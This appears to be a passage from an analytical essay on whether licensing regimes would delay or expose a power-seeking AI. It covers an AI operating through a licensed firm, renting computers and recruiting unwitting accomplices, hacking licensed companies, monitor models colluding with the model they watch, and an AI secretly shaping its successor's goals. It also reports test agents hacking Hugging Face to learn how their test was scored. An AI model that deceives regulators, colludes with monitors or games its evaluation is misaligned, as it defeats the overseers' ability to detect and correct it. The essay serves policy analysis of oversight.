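An AI inside a licensed company, as xAI's models now are at SpaceX, might not have to apply for anything. This is a problem for the arguments that licensing would delay the AI and expose it to scrutiny, because the company has already waited for approval and answered the officials' questions.

How much the company can do without asking again depends on what its licence covers. A carrier's authority to fly covers a business, so the carrier can adopt new scheduling software without a new approval. A drug approval, an aircraft type certificate or a registration to hold pathogens covers much less, so new plans need a new review. These narrower licences would be most effective against an AI that had taken over a respectable firm.

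Bank conditions fall in between, because Erebor and SmartBiz must clear significant changes to their plans with the OCC only in their first three years. An official would have to decide whether handing lending decisions to an AI counts as a significant change. The requirement also works only if the bank's managers tell the OCC about the change, and Farmington's managers failed to tell their own regulator.

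Alexander suggests that an AI company could simply buy a car maker, and licensing seems unlikely to prevent this. No regulator checks the character of a car factory's buyer, as the OCC and the Federal Reserve do for a bank's, though antitrust officials could delay a large deal. The new owner would presumably keep the plant's environmental permits and need changes to them if it made something much dirtier. However, a highly valued AI company may not have enough cash for the purchase, and the car maker's shareholders would have to agree to sell.

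### Do regulators keep their pace in a race?

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators did. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear the cost of the harm. They expect less of a race between countries, because a careless country's accidents mostly happen at home. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and fear of accidents produced a backlash that held back the nuclear power industry in many places.

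Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though in *AI 2027* a military race leads governments to waive the rules. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict might accept harm at home to help its AI industry win, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. In 2026, the state and the Justice Department both defended the Southaven turbines against the neighbours' objections, which is at least a partial example. The harm was air pollution rather than an AI accident, but the government was making the kind of trade-off they described.

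Other agencies, including the NRC and the FDA, have also sped up when leaders wanted them to. But staff, courts and ordinary slowness can still obstruct a president who wants to move quickly. FDA reviewers rejected or delayed some drugs that had priority vouchers, the FAA missed the president's target for its drone rule, and a judge allowed the Southaven case to continue.

None of these episodes directly tests the claim in *AI 2027*, because nobody involved believed that a rival country was months away from superintelligence. In the scenario, frightened officials do worse than speed up a permit. A committee of company and government representatives hears evidence that an AI is working against its makers, and votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The committee had the power to refuse. The argument from exposure assumes that officials will use that power,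 and fear of losing a race may be the most likely reason they wouldn't.

Slow reviews could also become harder to defend as technology speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, expects AI to compress a century of technical progress into a decade, while institutions with "rigid schedules" lag behind. At ten times the present speed, a 120-day review would span as much technical change as more than three years do now, and the applicant's plans might change before an official approved them. The paper warns that people under this kind of pressure may make rushed decisions, and it recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of advanced AI in government.

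AI could let regulators ask just as many questions in less time. But a regulator might review an application with a copy of the same AI that was secretly directing the applicant. In *AI 2027*, an AI company uses older models to watch Agent-5, and the most capable of them is colluding with it. A regulator would be safer using a different developer's model, with people checking its work.

### Capabilities that no licence covers

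An AI needs no licence for some of the things it might do to gain power, such as renting computers, sending messages and trying to persuade people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. But an accomplice who is paid well to sign a lease may not think they are doing that, especially if they don't know who the client is.

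Hacking is illegal, but hackers don't have to wait for a licence or a delivery of supplies. Alexander expects hacking to frighten people before biological weapons do, partly because hackers don't need laboratory supplies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to gain power, but no licensing requirement delayed them.

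Hacking could also weaken other licences as barriers. Without appearing on a licence application, an AI that got into the systems of a phone company, a bank or a drone operator could do what that company's licences allow until somebody noticed.

### Would an official notice?

None of the eight cases involved an applicant known to be taking secret instructions from an AI, so they don't show how often regulators would catch one. An AI that deceived a regulator would also leave no public record of it. The closest evidence comes from people who hid something. The OCC caught bunq's shifting explanations of its funding, but the NRC missed that the auditors' firms were fictitious.

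An AI would probably write more consistent papers than bunq did, so officials would lose one of the signs they look for. It would do worse in interviews, because a human would have to attend them. It would also need more people as its plans grew, and any of them might talk, as a former worker at the Las Vegas house did.

Delay and exposure can be combined in a small calculation. Suppose that, in each month of waiting, there is a chance p that somebody notices the deception. After n months, the chance that somebody has noticed is

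$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If officials look carefully and the monthly chance of discovery, p, is 5%, an eight-month wait like Erebor's gives a 34% chance of discovery. If they hardly look and p is 0.5%, the same wait gives 4%, and reaching 34% would take nearly seven years. These monthly figures are invented, and the real chance would vary from month to month, since an examiner's visit is much more likely to reveal something than a week when the application sits in a pile. Still, making a review more thorough can achieve as much as making it many times longer, and it burdens honest applicants less.

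A long wait also matters because developers often replace their best models, sometimes within months. An AI that applied for a bank charter might no longer be running when the bank opened, and would then need its successor to have the same goals. In *AI 2027*, the AI secretly designs its successor to serve the AI's own aims. An AI that could not do this would have a reason to act before the approval arrived, by choosing something that needs no licence.
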